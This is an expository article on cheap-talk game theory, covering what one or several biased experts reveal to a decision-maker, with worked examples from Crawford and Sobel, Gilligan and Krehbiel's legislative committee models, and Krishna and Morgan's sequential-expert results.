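# Consulting several biased experts: multi-sender and multidimensional cheap talk

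## What one biased expert will reveal, and why a second might help

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Economists and political scientists use models of cheap talk to study advice. The expert knows something relevant that the decision-maker does not, and the two want somewhat different decisions. Researchers use multi-sender models to study whether the decision-maker can learn everything by comparing reports from several experts who know the same facts and have interests of their own. In multidimensional models, the decision can cover several issues at once, such as the size of a budget and how to divide it.

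Decision makers often need advice from experts they cannot take at face value. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives the examples of investment banks that advise on the mergers and share issues they profit from, and economic and military advisers whose political futures may depend on the decisions they recommend.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a single biased expert will reveal. Their answer is the benchmark for judging any gain from a second expert. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey independently developed a similar game in a paper that circulated in 1981.

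### The model

The decision-maker does not know the state θ, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. For example, θ could be the right level of spending on a public project. The expert observes θ exactly and sends her a message, and she then chooses an action y. Her payoff is −(y−θ)², so she would choose y = θ if she knew the state.

The expert's payoff is −(y−θ−b)², where b is his bias, so he would like the action to be θ + b. With b = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, the decision maker wants to spend 0.4 and he wants her to spend 0.5. Both of them know b. Unless stated otherwise, b is positive, so he always wants a somewhat higher action than she does. Both still want a higher action when the state is higher, and this shared interest makes communication possible. A job applicant who wants the highest wage whatever his ability shares no such interest with the employer, so his cheap talk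 conveys nothing.

The uniform state and squared losses simplify the arithmetic, but Crawford and Sobel's result does not depend on them. According to *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), the result requires smooth payoffs with a single best action for each party in each state, best actions that rise with the state, and an expert whose best action is higher than the decision-maker's in every state.

### What counts as an equilibrium

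The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which for one expert comes down to three conditions:

- After every message, the decision-maker takes the action that is best for her given what she then believes about the state.
- She forms those beliefs from the expert's actual reporting habits by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, wherever the rule applies.
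- In every state, the expert sends a message that is best for him given how she will respond.

The qualification "wherever the rule applies" matters because Bayes' rule can't determine what the decision-maker should believe after a message that the expert never sends in equilibrium. She must still believe something, and this is called an off-path belief. With one expert, off-path beliefs hardly matter. Sobel shows that any equilibrium outcome can also arise from strategies that use every message some of the time. The decision-maker treats an unused message as a synonym for a used one, and the expert alternates between the two. Off-path beliefs do matter when two experts both report the exact state, because every pair of differing reports is then off the path, and what she would believe after such a pair determines whether the experts do best by reporting honestly.

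The extremes are a fully revealing equilibrium, in which the decision-maker always learns the exact state, and a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and she ignores them.

Babbling is always an equilibrium, even when the expert and the decision maker want exactly the same thing. If she ignores all messages, he has no reason to choose them with care, and she is right to ignore messages chosen without regard to the state. Valsecchi (2018) points out in *Learning from Experts* that the lowest expectations of an expert are therefore self-fulfilling. For this reason, claims in this literature about how much experts reveal usually concern the most informative equilibrium, though the definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that people will reach it.

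### One expert reveals only an interval

Full revelation fails with one expert because he can allow for any fixed discount the decision-maker applies to his reports. If she took every report literally, he would report θ + b in state θ and get exactly what he wants. If she learned to subtract b from each report, he would add 2b instead.

A biased expert's vague report can be credible even when a precise one would not be. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the expert in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. The number of intervals has a finite maximum, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one (babbling) up to that maximum. The theorem still stands, but *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original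 proof, gives a counterexample and supplies a correct version.

In the uniform case the maximum takes a few lines to derive. Let the breaks between intervals lie at a₁, a₂ and so on, with a₀ = 0 and the last one equal to 1. When the decision-maker learns only that the state lies between two neighbouring breaks, her best action is the midpoint. An expert whose state falls exactly on the break aₙ must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above. Otherwise experts in states just to one side of the break would switch messages. Since his losses are symmetric, indifference means that his favourite action, aₙ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

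aₙ + b = ½ [ (aₙ₋₁ + aₙ)/2 + (aₙ + aₙ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

(aₙ₊₁ − aₙ) = (aₙ − aₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The expert wants to exaggerate, and what stops him is that the next message up is vaguer and would carry the action too far. If the lowest interval has length d, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when Nd + 2N(N−1)b = 1. Since d must be positive, N intervals are possible only if

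2N(N−1)b < 1

Under this rule, doubling the number of intervals requires cutting the bias to roughly a quarter of its size. Even an expert with a bias of one part in a thousand can distinguish at most 22 intervals.

### A worked case: b = 1/12

The condition requires the left side to be below 1. It is 4/12 for N = 2 but exactly 1 for N = 3, so the expert can convey at most two messages, "low" and "high". The lower interval has length (1 − 4b)/2 = 1/3, so the two intervals meet at 1/3. The decision-maker chooses the midpoint of the interval the expert reports, which is 1/6 for "low" and 2/3 for "high".

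At the break, the expert would like the action 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. He is indifferent between the actions 1/6 and 2/3 because 1/6 is too low by 1/4 and 2/3 is too high by the same amount. At a slightly lower state, θ = 0.30, he would like about 0.38. An honest "low" leads to the action 0.17, while a false "high" leads to 0.67, which is further from what he wants. He therefore tells the truth, although the resulting action is well below the one he would like.

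Within an interval of length L, the decision-maker's average squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Her expected loss is therefore (1/3)³/12 + (2/3)³/12 = 1/36, or about 0.028. With no advice she would choose 1/2, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. One biased expert thus removes two thirds of her loss, and a second might remove the remaining third.

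The expert also loses from his own vagueness. In any equilibrium of this model, his expected loss equals hers plus b². With two messages he loses 1/36 + 1/144, about 0.035. If she always knew the exact state, he would lose only 1/144, about 0.007. So before he learns the state, he too would prefer full revelation. Once he knows it, he has an incentive to shade his report, and because she expects this, both end up worse off than under full revelation.

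The same method gives the figures for other biases. Krishna and Morgan work out the cases 1/40 and 1/9.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Breaks | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 |
| 1/12 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.0278 |
| 1/9 | 2 | 5/18 | 0.0332 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The last row follows from the condition with N = 2, which is 4b < 1. Suppose b is at least 1/4 and there is a break at some a above 0. The two actions would be a/2 and (1 + a)/2, and their midpoint is a/2 + 1/4. The expert at the break wants a + b, which is higher than the midpoint, so he would say "high". This is true for every a above 0, so only babbling is left.

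That limit applies to a single message from the expert. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) study longer conversations in the same model. Chance events that neither side controls decide whether these conversations continue. Krishna and Morgan had already shown that two rounds of this kind allow some communication up to a bias of b = 1/√8, about 0.35. Chen and colleagues find that further rounds keep improving the outcome for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8. Past a bias of 1/2, even a neutral mediator cannot improve on babbling.

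Theory gives some support for expecting the most informative equilibrium in the one-message game. Both parties prefer it before the state is known, provided a further condition holds, as it does in the uniform case. Sobel also describes a test, introduced by Navin Kartik, under which an expert in state 0 should do at least as well in equilibrium as he would if the decision-maker knew the state was 0. Babbling fails this test at b = 1/12, because the expert wants 1/12 and gets 1/2, when he would prefer the 0 he would get if the decision-maker knew the state. The two-message equilibrium just passes, because it gives him 1/6, which is as far from 1/12 as 0 is. Ying Chen, Kartik and Sobel showed that, under the same further condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

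### Two neighbouring models

Cheap talk is easy to confuse with two other models of advice. In verifiable disclosure, the expert can withhold what he knows but cannot lie, just as a pianist can prove her skill by playing well or hide it by playing badly. In Bayesian persuasion, he can lie, but he commits to a reporting rule before he learns the facts, and the decision-maker sees the rule. Frechette (2017) covers all three models in one experimental design. The sender first chooses a rule and may then secretly revise it, and the probability that the original rule determines the message measures his power to commit. When messages are unverifiable, the design ranges from cheap talk at a probability of zero to Bayesian persuasion at a probability of one.

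The expert with b = 1/12 can convey only "low" or "high" because he can neither commit to a reporting rule nor prove his claims. If he could commit, he would choose to report the exact state, since his expected loss is always hers plus a constant. If he could prove his claims and could not lie, she could assume the lowest state consistent with whatever he showed her, and he would do best to show her everything.

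### What a second expert could add

In their dictionary entry *Cheap Talk* (2018), Krishna and Morgan list three ways to get more information from a biased expert: talk to him at greater length, write a contract with him, or ask somebody else as well. Asking a second expert might help for two quite different reasons.

One reason a second expert might help is that two vague reports may be vague in different places. Suppose the decision-maker consults an expert with bias 1/40 and another with bias 1/9, and neither knows about the other. The first tells her which of four intervals contains the state, and the second tells her which of two. Together, the reports divide the states into five intervals, and Krishna and Morgan compute that her expected loss falls from 0.0083 to 0.0081. This tiny gain disappears once the experts learn of each other, because the first expert would then profit from pushing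 the action up in states near 1/10.

The other reason to consult a second expert is that the decision-maker can compare the two reports, which could help her far more. Both experts know the same number, so if each is supposed to report it exactly, their reports should match. If one shades his report while the other is honest, she will see a mismatch. When there is only one expert, an exaggeration looks just like an honest report of a higher state, but a second expert's report can reveal the discrepancy, even if his own bias is −1/12. If a mismatch reliably led to something the liar disliked, neither expert would lie, and she would learn the state exactly despite having no reason to trust either of them.

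When the two reports differ, the decision maker knows that someone lied but not who. If one expert reports 0.4 and the other 0.6, the state may be 0.4, with the second expert exaggerating, or 0.6, with the first understating it. Knowing their biases may not help, because if the first expert wants a lower action and the second a higher one, each has given the report she would expect from him if he were lying. She can respond with only one action, and it has to deter both possible liars.

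If she could commit to a response in advance, she could easily solve this by announcing that she will choose y = 10, a level of spending every party would hate, whenever the reports differ. For biases of the size considered here, neither expert would then misreport while the other told the truth, and she would never have to carry out the threat. In cheap talk she cannot commit, so the threat is not credible. Once the reports are in, she still knows that the state lies between 0 and 1, so choosing 10 would hurt her, and the experts know this. Her response must be the best action under some belief about the state, which rules out anything below 0 or above 1. The harshest punishments left to her are the two ends of this range, and an expert who already wants an action close to one end loses little when she chooses it.

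Even within the range, her beliefs may be implausible. If the experts report 0.4 and 0.6, she will choose an action of 0 only if she is convinced that the state is 0, which neither expert reported. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because Bayes' rule does not apply to a pair of reports that should never occur. Much of the later argument over whether two biased experts are enough concerns which beliefs should be allowed after such reports.

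## Legislative committees as competing advisors, 1987–1993

Political scientists studying legislative committees were the first to model several biased experts advising one decision-maker. Members of the US House of Representatives cannot study every bill on farm subsidies or bank regulation, so they leave most of that work to standing committees. Committee members learn what a policy is likely to do, but they often want a different policy from the median member of the full chamber, whose vote decides the outcome. Members of one committee may also disagree, and some bills go to several committees, so the chamber may hear from informed people who want to move policy in opposite directions.

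The full chamber, which this literature calls the floor, is the decision-maker here. Unlike the decision-maker in pure cheap talk, it can restrict its own choices through its rules for amending bills:

- Under the open rule, the floor may amend the bill however it likes. The committee's bill is then only advice, and the game is cheap talk.
- Under the closed rule, the floor must either pass the bill as written or keep the status quo.
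- Under the modified rule, two committee members each propose a bill, and the floor chooses between the two bills and the status quo.

The US Constitution lets each chamber of Congress set its own rules, in principle by simple majority, so it is puzzling that a majority would ever vote to give up its right to amend bills.

### One committee under two rules

In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argued that the floor gives up its right to amend bills in order to get better information. In their model the floor first chooses the open or the closed rule. The committee then decides whether to pay a cost k to learn the state, and proposes a bill. The floor knows whether the committee has studied the matter but not what it found.

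Under the open rule, the model is the same as the single-expert game, and the floor's expected loss is 0.028 when the committee's bias is b = 1/12.

Under the closed rule, suppose the status quo is 1/2, which is also what the floor would choose without information. For the same bias, the equilibrium has three parts:

- If the state is below 5/12 or above 3/4, the committee proposes its own favourite policy, θ + 1/12. The floor accepts because the status quo is at least as far from what it wants. It can also work out the state exactly by subtracting 1/12 from the bill.
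- If the state is between 5/12 and 7/12, the floor keeps the status quo.
- If the state is between 7/12 and 3/4, the committee proposes 5/6 whatever the exact state. The floor learns only that the state is in this range, and is just willing to accept.

The floor's expected loss falls to 0.010. Of that, 0.007 (b²) is what Gilligan and Krehbiel call a distributional loss, which arises because policy is on average 1/12 higher than the floor wants. The remaining 0.003 is an informational loss, which comes from policy varying around that average. The floor accepts this bias because the policy is much better informed.

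The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to study the matter. With b = 1/12, the committee will do so if the cost is at most 0.056 under the open rule and 0.087 under the closed rule. Under the open rule, the floor gains as much from the information as the committee does, but the committee ignores the floor's gain, so it sometimes stays uninformed when the joint gain would exceed the cost.

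The advantage of the closed rule shrinks as the committee becomes more extreme. In the uniform case, if the bias is below about 0.157, the floor does at least as well under the closed rule as under the open rule, whatever the cost of information. Above that, the floor prefers the closed rule only if the committee would not otherwise gather information. If the committee is very extreme, the floor always prefers to keep its right to amend.

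All this depends on the floor's commitment not to amend the bill. If the state is 0.3, the committee proposes about 0.383, and the floor infers the state and would then like to amend the bill to 0.3. A committee that expected this would stop revealing what it knew. The problem is worse in the real House, because the Rules Committee writes the rule for a bill after the bill has left its committee. Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge this, but answer that precedent and long-serving leaders who care about their reputations allow the House to approximate a commitment.

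They offer energy policy in the 1970s as an illustration. After several sessions ended without a national energy law, the House set up a special committee with its own staff and more moderate members than many of the committees that handled energy. It then allowed only that committee to offer amendments, and the legislation passed. The case fits the theory, but the House changed the cost of information, the committee's bias and the rule all at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the rule contributed.

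### The rival explanation

Gilligan and Krehbiel were arguing against scholars who explained committee power without considering information. In the distributive theory, legislators use committees to divide up benefits. Members from farming districts control farm policy, members with military bases control defence, and neither group interferes with the other. Committee control makes these bargains credible because it protects each group's benefits from a later majority that might want to take them back. On this view, restrictive rules protect the bargains.

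Shepsle and Weingast argued in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that a committee's power cannot come only from its right to propose bills or block them at the start, because other members can force a bill out of committee or amend what it proposes. They looked for the source of that power in the later stages of the process, especially in the power to veto. Gilligan and Krehbiel replied that such models leave out both information and the floor's choice of rules. If a majority chooses the rules, a committee will have only as much power as the majority finds useful.

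The distributive theory predicts that committees will be full of preference outliers, members whose views are far from the chamber's median. Under the informational theory, the floor has reason to avoid outliers because they tell it less.

### Two members with opposing biases

In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the model to a committee with two informed members, one with bias b and the other with bias −b. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues later tested the model in the laboratory, and their 2017 paper, *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, sets out its equilibria in the notation used here.

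Under the open rule, both members report the state, and the floor follows them if they agree. If they disagree, it treats the reports as uninformative and chooses 1/2. This deters lying only when the state is far enough from 1/2. Suppose the state is 0.4 and b = 1/12. The member who wants higher policy would like 0.483. Agreement gives him 0.4, which is 0.083 too low, while disagreement gives him 0.5, which is only 0.017 too high, so he lies. At a state of 0.2 he would like 0.283, and 0.5 is much worse for him than 0.2, so he tells the truth.

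In general, one member has an incentive to disagree with the other whenever the state is within 2b of 1/2. The floor then learns only that the state is in this range, and chooses 1/2. It learns any other state exactly. The range is 4b wide, so the expected loss is 16b³/3. For b = 1/12 this is 0.003, about a ninth of the loss with one committee member under the same rule.

Under the closed rule, one member proposes a bill and the other can only comment on it. Here the member with the upward bias proposes. When the state is within b of the status quo, the status quo lies between the two members' favourite policies, so any change would hurt one of them and the status quo survives. For states between 1/2 + b and 1/2 + 3b, the proposer offers a compromise just good enough that his opponent doesn't prefer the status quo. For all other states he proposes his own favourite and his opponent confirms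 the facts.

Each compromise bill corresponds to a single state, so the floor is uncertain about the state only over a range of width 2b, half as wide as under the open rule. In this sense, a restrictive rule improves information even when the committee is divided. But the variance of the outcome around its average falls by only 16b⁴, and in exchange the floor accepts policies that lean towards the proposer.

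The floor's expected losses can be worked out from these equilibria:

| Committee and rule | b = 1/12 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| One member, open rule | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| One member, closed rule | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| Two opposed members, open rule | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| Two opposed members, closed rule | 0.005 | 0.014 |

With two opposed members, the floor does better under the open rule when b is below 1/8 and under the closed rule when b is just above 1/8. For these biases, adding an opponent helps the floor more than changing the rule does.

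The losses also rise with the bias b in every row. Battaglini and colleagues call this the outlier principle, meaning that more extreme members reveal less. Under the open rule with two members, doubling b multiplies the loss by eight, and at b = 1/4 the uninformative range covers every possible state.

The open-rule result rests on what the floor believes when committee members disagree. If one member reports 0.90 and the other 0.92, the floor ignores both reports. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this response but does not require it, and Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that with other beliefs the open and modified rules can both produce full revelation. The case for restricting amendments when a committee is divided therefore depends on which equilibrium legislators play.

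### Experts who each know only a little

Both members in the 1989 model know the state exactly, so the floor can check one against the other. David Austen-Smith studied advisors whose information is imperfect. In 1990 he modelled legislative debate as cheap talk among members with private information. *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) models bills referred to more than one committee under the open rule. It shows that an expert who would be truthful as the only advisor may not be when there is another, and that referring a bill to the experts in turn can work better than referring it to them all at once.

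A small example shows how both effects can arise. The state θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each of two experts sees a signal that is "high" with probability θ and "low" otherwise, and the two signals are independent given θ.

With one truthful expert, the floor chooses 1/3 after "low" and 2/3 after "high". An expert who saw "low" but reports "high" raises the action by 1/3. With squared losses, he gains only if this increase is less than twice his bias, so he reports truthfully as long as his bias is at most 1/6.

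With two truthful experts, the floor chooses 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how many of them report "high". One false report now moves the action by only 1/4, so an expert is truthful only if his bias is at most 1/8. An expert with a bias of 0.15 would be honest if he were the only source, because a lie would push policy too far even for him. He would lie if he had an honest colleague, because the colleague's report reduces the lie's effect enough that he prefers the result to that of telling the truth.

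Suppose this expert now speaks first, in public, followed by a second expert with a bias of 0.1 who reports truthfully if the first has said "low" and babbles if the first has said "high". A false "high" then also hurts the first expert by depriving the floor of the second report, which makes its decision less informed. Given these losses, he is truthful as long as his bias is at most 3/16, so an expert with a bias of 0.15 now tells the truth.

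The floor's expected loss in this sequential equilibrium is 7/144, or 0.049, compared with 0.056 when it hears only one truthful expert. The experts could not achieve the lower loss by reporting simultaneously, because the second expert could not adjust how candid he was to the first expert's report. Reporting in sequence helps here because it lets the second expert tell the floor less after one of the two possible first reports.

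### Evidence from Congress

Researchers first looked for evidence in the membership of committees. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) lists the main studies, which disagree. Ray (1980), Weingast and Marshall (1988), and Dion and Huber (1996) reported that many or most committees are outliers. Krehbiel (1990, 1991) and Cox and McCubbins (1993) found no convincing evidence that committees are systematically outliers. Poole and Rosenthal (1997) found that most committees in most Congresses were not outliers. They also found that Democratic committee members became much less representative after the 83rd House (1953–1954), mainly on Agriculture, Armed Services, Veterans' Affairs, and Education and Labor.

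The evidence on rules is just as divided. Dion and Huber found that more biased committees were more likely to get closed rules, which counts against the informational theory. Krehbiel reported the opposite in his reply, *Restrictive Rules Reconsidered* (1997). Studies of rule choice also found that committees with more varied preferences tended to get more restrictive rules. That agrees with the 1989 model, but leaders might also give these committees restrictive rules to protect a delicate compromise.

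Even if committees were clearly shown to be outliers, the informational theory would still have to explain why a floor that wants honest information appoints them instead of committees that share its views. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues offer an explanation in which the committee has to get its information from a lobbyist. If the lobbyist's bias is small, the floor does best with a closed rule and a committee that shares the lobbyist's preferences, because he will speak freely to it. If his bias is moderate, a closed rule is still best, but the best committee lies between him and the floor. If his bias is large, the floor does best with an open rule and a committee biased against him. Such a committee sometimes reports a low figure when he has asked for a high one, so the floor grants more after a low figure than it would if it took the figure at face value. A lobbyist whose true need is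 low therefore loses less by admitting it.

Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, applied a version of this model to the US House from January 2001 to January 2011. They could not observe the lobbyists, so they used each bill's sponsor as a stand-in. They measured preferences with DW-NOMINATE scores, which place legislators on a scale based on their recorded votes. They used the chair's score for the committee and the majority leader's score for the floor.

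The estimated probability of a closed rule was close to 1 for sponsors near the majority leader and close to 0 for those furthest away. For bills that fell under several committees' jurisdictions, the House had on average a little over three committees to choose from. The one it chose to lead was very likely to be the closest to the sponsor, unless the sponsor's bias was very large. Both patterns had a lot of variation around them, and both kinds of rule were common across most of the range of distances between sponsor and majority leader.

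The result on closed rules is weaker evidence for the informational theory than it looks. Since the floor's position is the majority leader's, a sponsor with little "bias" is one who votes like the majority leadership. The leadership also has great influence over the Rules Committee, so it could produce the same pattern by protecting its allies' bills from amendment, whether or not those bills carried any information.

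Better voting data would not solve this problem. A researcher cannot tell whether a committee reported honestly without knowing what its members knew when they wrote the bill, and Battaglini and colleagues point out that field data rarely record that. Voting scores also average a legislator's position over many issues, so they may miss his bias on a particular bill. If committees do inform the chamber, the votes used to measure preferences also partly reflect what the committees said.

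## Two experts who speak in turn, 1999–2001

In Austen-Smith's model, each expert knew only part of the truth, so a second expert added information as well as a check on the first. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise*, both experts know the state exactly, so a second expert can help only by changing what the two are willing to reveal. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2001.

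Both experts see the state and speak in public, one after the other. The second hears the first's message before sending his own, and then the decision-maker acts. Everyone knows both biases. The worked cases again use a uniformly distributed state and squared losses.

When experts speak in turn, perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires the second expert's reply to be the best one for him after anything the first might say, including a lie. A first expert who is tempted to lie therefore has to predict how the second, who knows the truth and has his own interests, will respond.

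### Why full revelation fails

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the decision-maker always learned the exact state. Let the first speaker have a bias of 0.05 and the second a bias of 0.1, so both want higher actions than she does. The state is 0.40, but the first speaker sends the message he would send if the state were 0.41.

If the state really were 0.41, the second speaker would give a reply that led to the action 0.41, so he must prefer that action to any other he could bring about. His ideal action in that state is 0.51, and he would prefer anything between 0.41 and 0.61 to 0.41, so no reply can lead to an action in that range. In the true state, his ideal is 0.50. The best he can get is still 0.41, because 0.61 is slightly further from 0.50, so he backs up the lie. The first speaker then gets 0.41, which he prefers to 0.40, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

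Opposing biases make small lies harder, but they don't rule them out everywhere. Suppose the first speaker wants lower actions, and the second has a bias of 0.1 upwards. In most states the second speaker can punish an understatement by pushing the action up a long way, but he can't do this at the top of the range. If the state is 1 and the first speaker reports 0.99, the same reasoning rules out every action between 0.99 and 1.19. The decision-maker never goes above 1, so the second speaker has to settle for 0.99.

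Krishna and Morgan prove that full revelation is impossible in this game whatever the two biases are. The result depends on the experts speaking in turn. Experts who report at the same time cannot adapt to each other's lies, and they can reveal everything even when their biases point the same way.

### Two experts who want to push the same way

In Krishna and Morgan's example, the first speaker has a bias of 1/40 and the second has a bias of 1/9. They call the expert with the smaller bias more loyal. If the decision maker consulted only him, he would tell her which of four intervals contains the state, and her expected loss would be 0.0083.

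In the equilibrium they work out for the two together, the breaks are at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. She takes the midpoint of each interval, so the four actions are about 0.003, 0.064, 0.231 and 0.669. Each break holds for a different reason:

- At 22/180, the first speaker is indifferent between 0.064 and 0.231.
- At 61/180, the second speaker is indifferent between 0.231 and 0.669.
- At 1/180, the first speaker prefers the lower action and the second prefers the higher one. What keeps the first speaker honest is the reply he would provoke. If he claims that the state is below 1/180, his colleague can object and bring about 0.231. The colleague wants to do this only if the claim is false.

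There are still four intervals, but the top one covers about two thirds of the range. The decision maker's expected loss is 0.025, three times what it would be if she consulted only the more loyal expert.

The poor result also holds in other equilibria. At any break, at least one expert must like the lower action at least as much as the higher one. If both preferred the higher action, they would also prefer it in states just below the break, and the first speaker would send the message for the higher interval, knowing that the second would not undo it. The more loyal expert must be content with the lower action if either expert is, because his favourite action is closer to the decision maker's. Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by at least four times his bias. When he speaks alone, the difference is exactly four times his bias. Any larger difference makes the intervals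 more unequal, which raises the decision maker's expected loss.

She therefore never gains from adding a less loyal expert whose bias points the same way. Before the state is known, the less loyal expert would also prefer to be left out, because his expected loss equals hers plus a constant.

The result covers only monotonic equilibria, in which a higher state never leads to a lower action. Every equilibrium with one expert has this property, but equilibria with two experts may not, and Krishna and Morgan deal with the possible exceptions in an appendix.

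### Two experts who want to push opposite ways

With biases of 1/12 and −1/12, either expert alone would give her two intervals and a loss of 0.028. Together they can give her three, with breaks at 2/9 and 7/9, if each answers one yes-or-no question.

The expert who wants higher actions speaks first and says whether the state is below 2/9. If he says yes, the decision maker chooses 1/9. If he says no, the expert who wants lower actions says whether the state is above 7/9, and she chooses 8/9 if he says yes and 1/2 if he says no. Each expert is credible because his "yes" moves the action in the direction he generally dislikes. At a state of 2/9, the first speaker would like 11/36, halfway between 1/9 and 1/2. At lower states he prefers 1/9 to 1/2, so he admits that the state is low. The decision maker's expected loss falls to 0.016.

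### The self-serving test

The same two experts can do far better if she listens to the second speaker in a particular way. Let the first speaker have the bias −1/12 and the second the bias b = 1/12. The procedure, which gives what is called a semi-revealing equilibrium, runs as follows:

1. The first speaker reports a state, m.
2. The second speaker either agrees or proposes a different action.
3. If he proposes something different, she supposes for a moment that m is true and asks whether he would then prefer his proposal to m. If he would, the proposal is self-serving, so she ignores it and chooses m.
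4. If he would not, she believes him and does what he proposes.

If the first speaker's report m were true, the second speaker's ideal action would be m + b, so he would prefer any action between m and m + 2b to m itself. The decision maker ignores proposals in that range and accepts all others.

When the state is 0.4, the first speaker wants an action of 0.317 and the second wants 0.483. If the first speaker reports 0.4, the decision maker ignores any proposal from the second between 0.4 and 0.567. Nothing outside that range is better for the second speaker than 0.4, so he agrees. If the first speaker reports 0.35 instead, she ignores only proposals between 0.35 and 0.517. The second speaker can then propose 0.517, which is much closer to 0.483 than 0.35 is, so the first speaker's lie raises the action from 0.4 to 0.517. A bigger understatement doesn't help the first speaker either, because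 it lets the second get exactly 0.483. Overstating the state can only raise the action, so the first speaker tells the truth.

The deterrent works only if the punishing action, m + 2b, is no higher than 1. She therefore learns every state up to 1 − 2b, which is 5/6 here. Above that, the first speaker says only that the state is in the top sixth of the range, and she chooses the middle of it, 11/12. Her expected loss is 2b³/3, or 0.0004, an eighth of the loss in Gilligan and Krehbiel's open-rule equilibrium for the same biases.

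The test doesn't reveal the true state after a lie. When the first expert reports 0.35 in state 0.4, the decision maker chooses 0.517 because she believes the second expert, who is also lying. This off-path belief is easier to defend than the belief that any disagreement means the state is 0, since it is reasonable to discount an objection that would benefit the objector even if he were wrong. But she has to apply the test exactly, and both experts have to know that she will.

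In one dimension, the end of the range limits the test. Miura (2014), in *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages*, notes that the test yields full revelation when the state can be any number but generally does not when the state has two dimensions, and proposes an extended version for that case. Kawai (2015), in *Sequential cheap talks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two experts who speak in turn to reveal everything about a state with several dimensions.

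### Extremists and the order of speaking

Experts who would reveal nothing on their own can still be useful together. A lone expert with a bias of 0.3 in either direction can only babble, and the decision-maker's loss is 0.083. If she hears two such experts with opposing biases and applies the test, she learns every state up to 0.4, and her loss falls to 0.018.

This stops working when the second speaker's bias is 1/2 or more. Krishna and Morgan call such an expert an extremist. He would rather have the action 1 than the truth in every state, even when the state is 0. Any higher action he proposed would therefore be self-serving, so he could never pass the test when objecting to an understatement. With two extremists, the decision maker learns nothing, whichever speaks first.

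With one extremist, the order matters a great deal. Suppose one expert has a bias of −0.6 and the other a bias of 0.1:

- If the extremist speaks first, she learns every state up to 0.8, and her expected loss is 0.0007.
- If the extremist speaks last, she does no better than with the moderate expert alone, whose two intervals leave her with a loss of 0.031.

The first expert's bias can be very large because the second can contradict him. Nobody speaks after the second expert, so the decision maker can use his objections only if his bias is small enough for some of them to be credible.

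A natural remedy is to let the first speaker reply. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan show that a round of rebuttal can produce full revelation when the biases are opposed, provided their sizes add up to no more than 1/2.

To see where this condition comes from, suppose the experts' biases are −1/12 and 1/12, and the one who wants lower actions speaks first. If the other expert speaks last, the test works for states up to 5/6. If the first speaker also speaks last, the test works, by symmetry, for states from 1/6 upwards. Rebuttal lets the decision maker use whichever order works. The first speaker begins by saying whether the state is above or below 1/2. If he says it is below, he reports it exactly and his colleague may object. If he says it is above, his colleague reports it exactly and he may object in the rebuttal. He does not gain by lying about which half the state is in.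 If he calls a high state low, his colleague can push the action up, and if he calls a low state high, his colleague, who wants higher actions, gets to name the state.

In general, the two orders cover the whole range if 2|b₁| is at most 1 − 2|b₂|, which is the same as the condition on the sum. Two experts with biases of −0.3 and 0.3 narrowly fail this condition.

| Experts with biases of size 1/12 | What she learns | Expected loss |
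|---|---|---|
| One expert | Which of two intervals | 0.0278 |
| Two opposed experts, one question each | Which of three intervals | 0.0161 |
| Two opposed experts, self-serving test | The exact state up to 5/6 | 0.0004 |
| Two opposed experts, test and rebuttal | The exact state | 0 |

Rebuttal never produces full revelation when the experts are biased in the same direction. Each is willing to go along with a small exaggeration, however many times they speak.

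### Other reasons to care who speaks first

Krishna and Morgan's experts care only about the decision. Experts who also want to look competent can be influenced by earlier speakers. In *Information aggregation in debate* (2001), Ottaviani and Sørensen study such experts when their information is imperfect. They find that it is not always best for the least expert member to speak first, although this is a familiar way to keep juniors from simply repeating what their seniors have said. A committee with abler members may even do worse, because its members can be more inclined to follow one another.

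In *Sequential Communication*, Evans and Reiche consider a decision-maker with three options and two experts, one biased and one unbiased. In their model, she always does best when the experts speak publicly and in sequence. Who should go first depends on how likely each expert thinks it is that their interests really conflict, given that a conflict is possible. Sometimes she should hear the unbiased expert first to silence him, and she may even prefer to replace him with a second biased expert.

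Lying may also require resources. A division head who wants to inflate a forecast may have to take staff off other work to produce the figures. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) gives the decision-maker only two options and assumes that bigger lies require more resources. The first report then sets a burden of proof for the second speaker.

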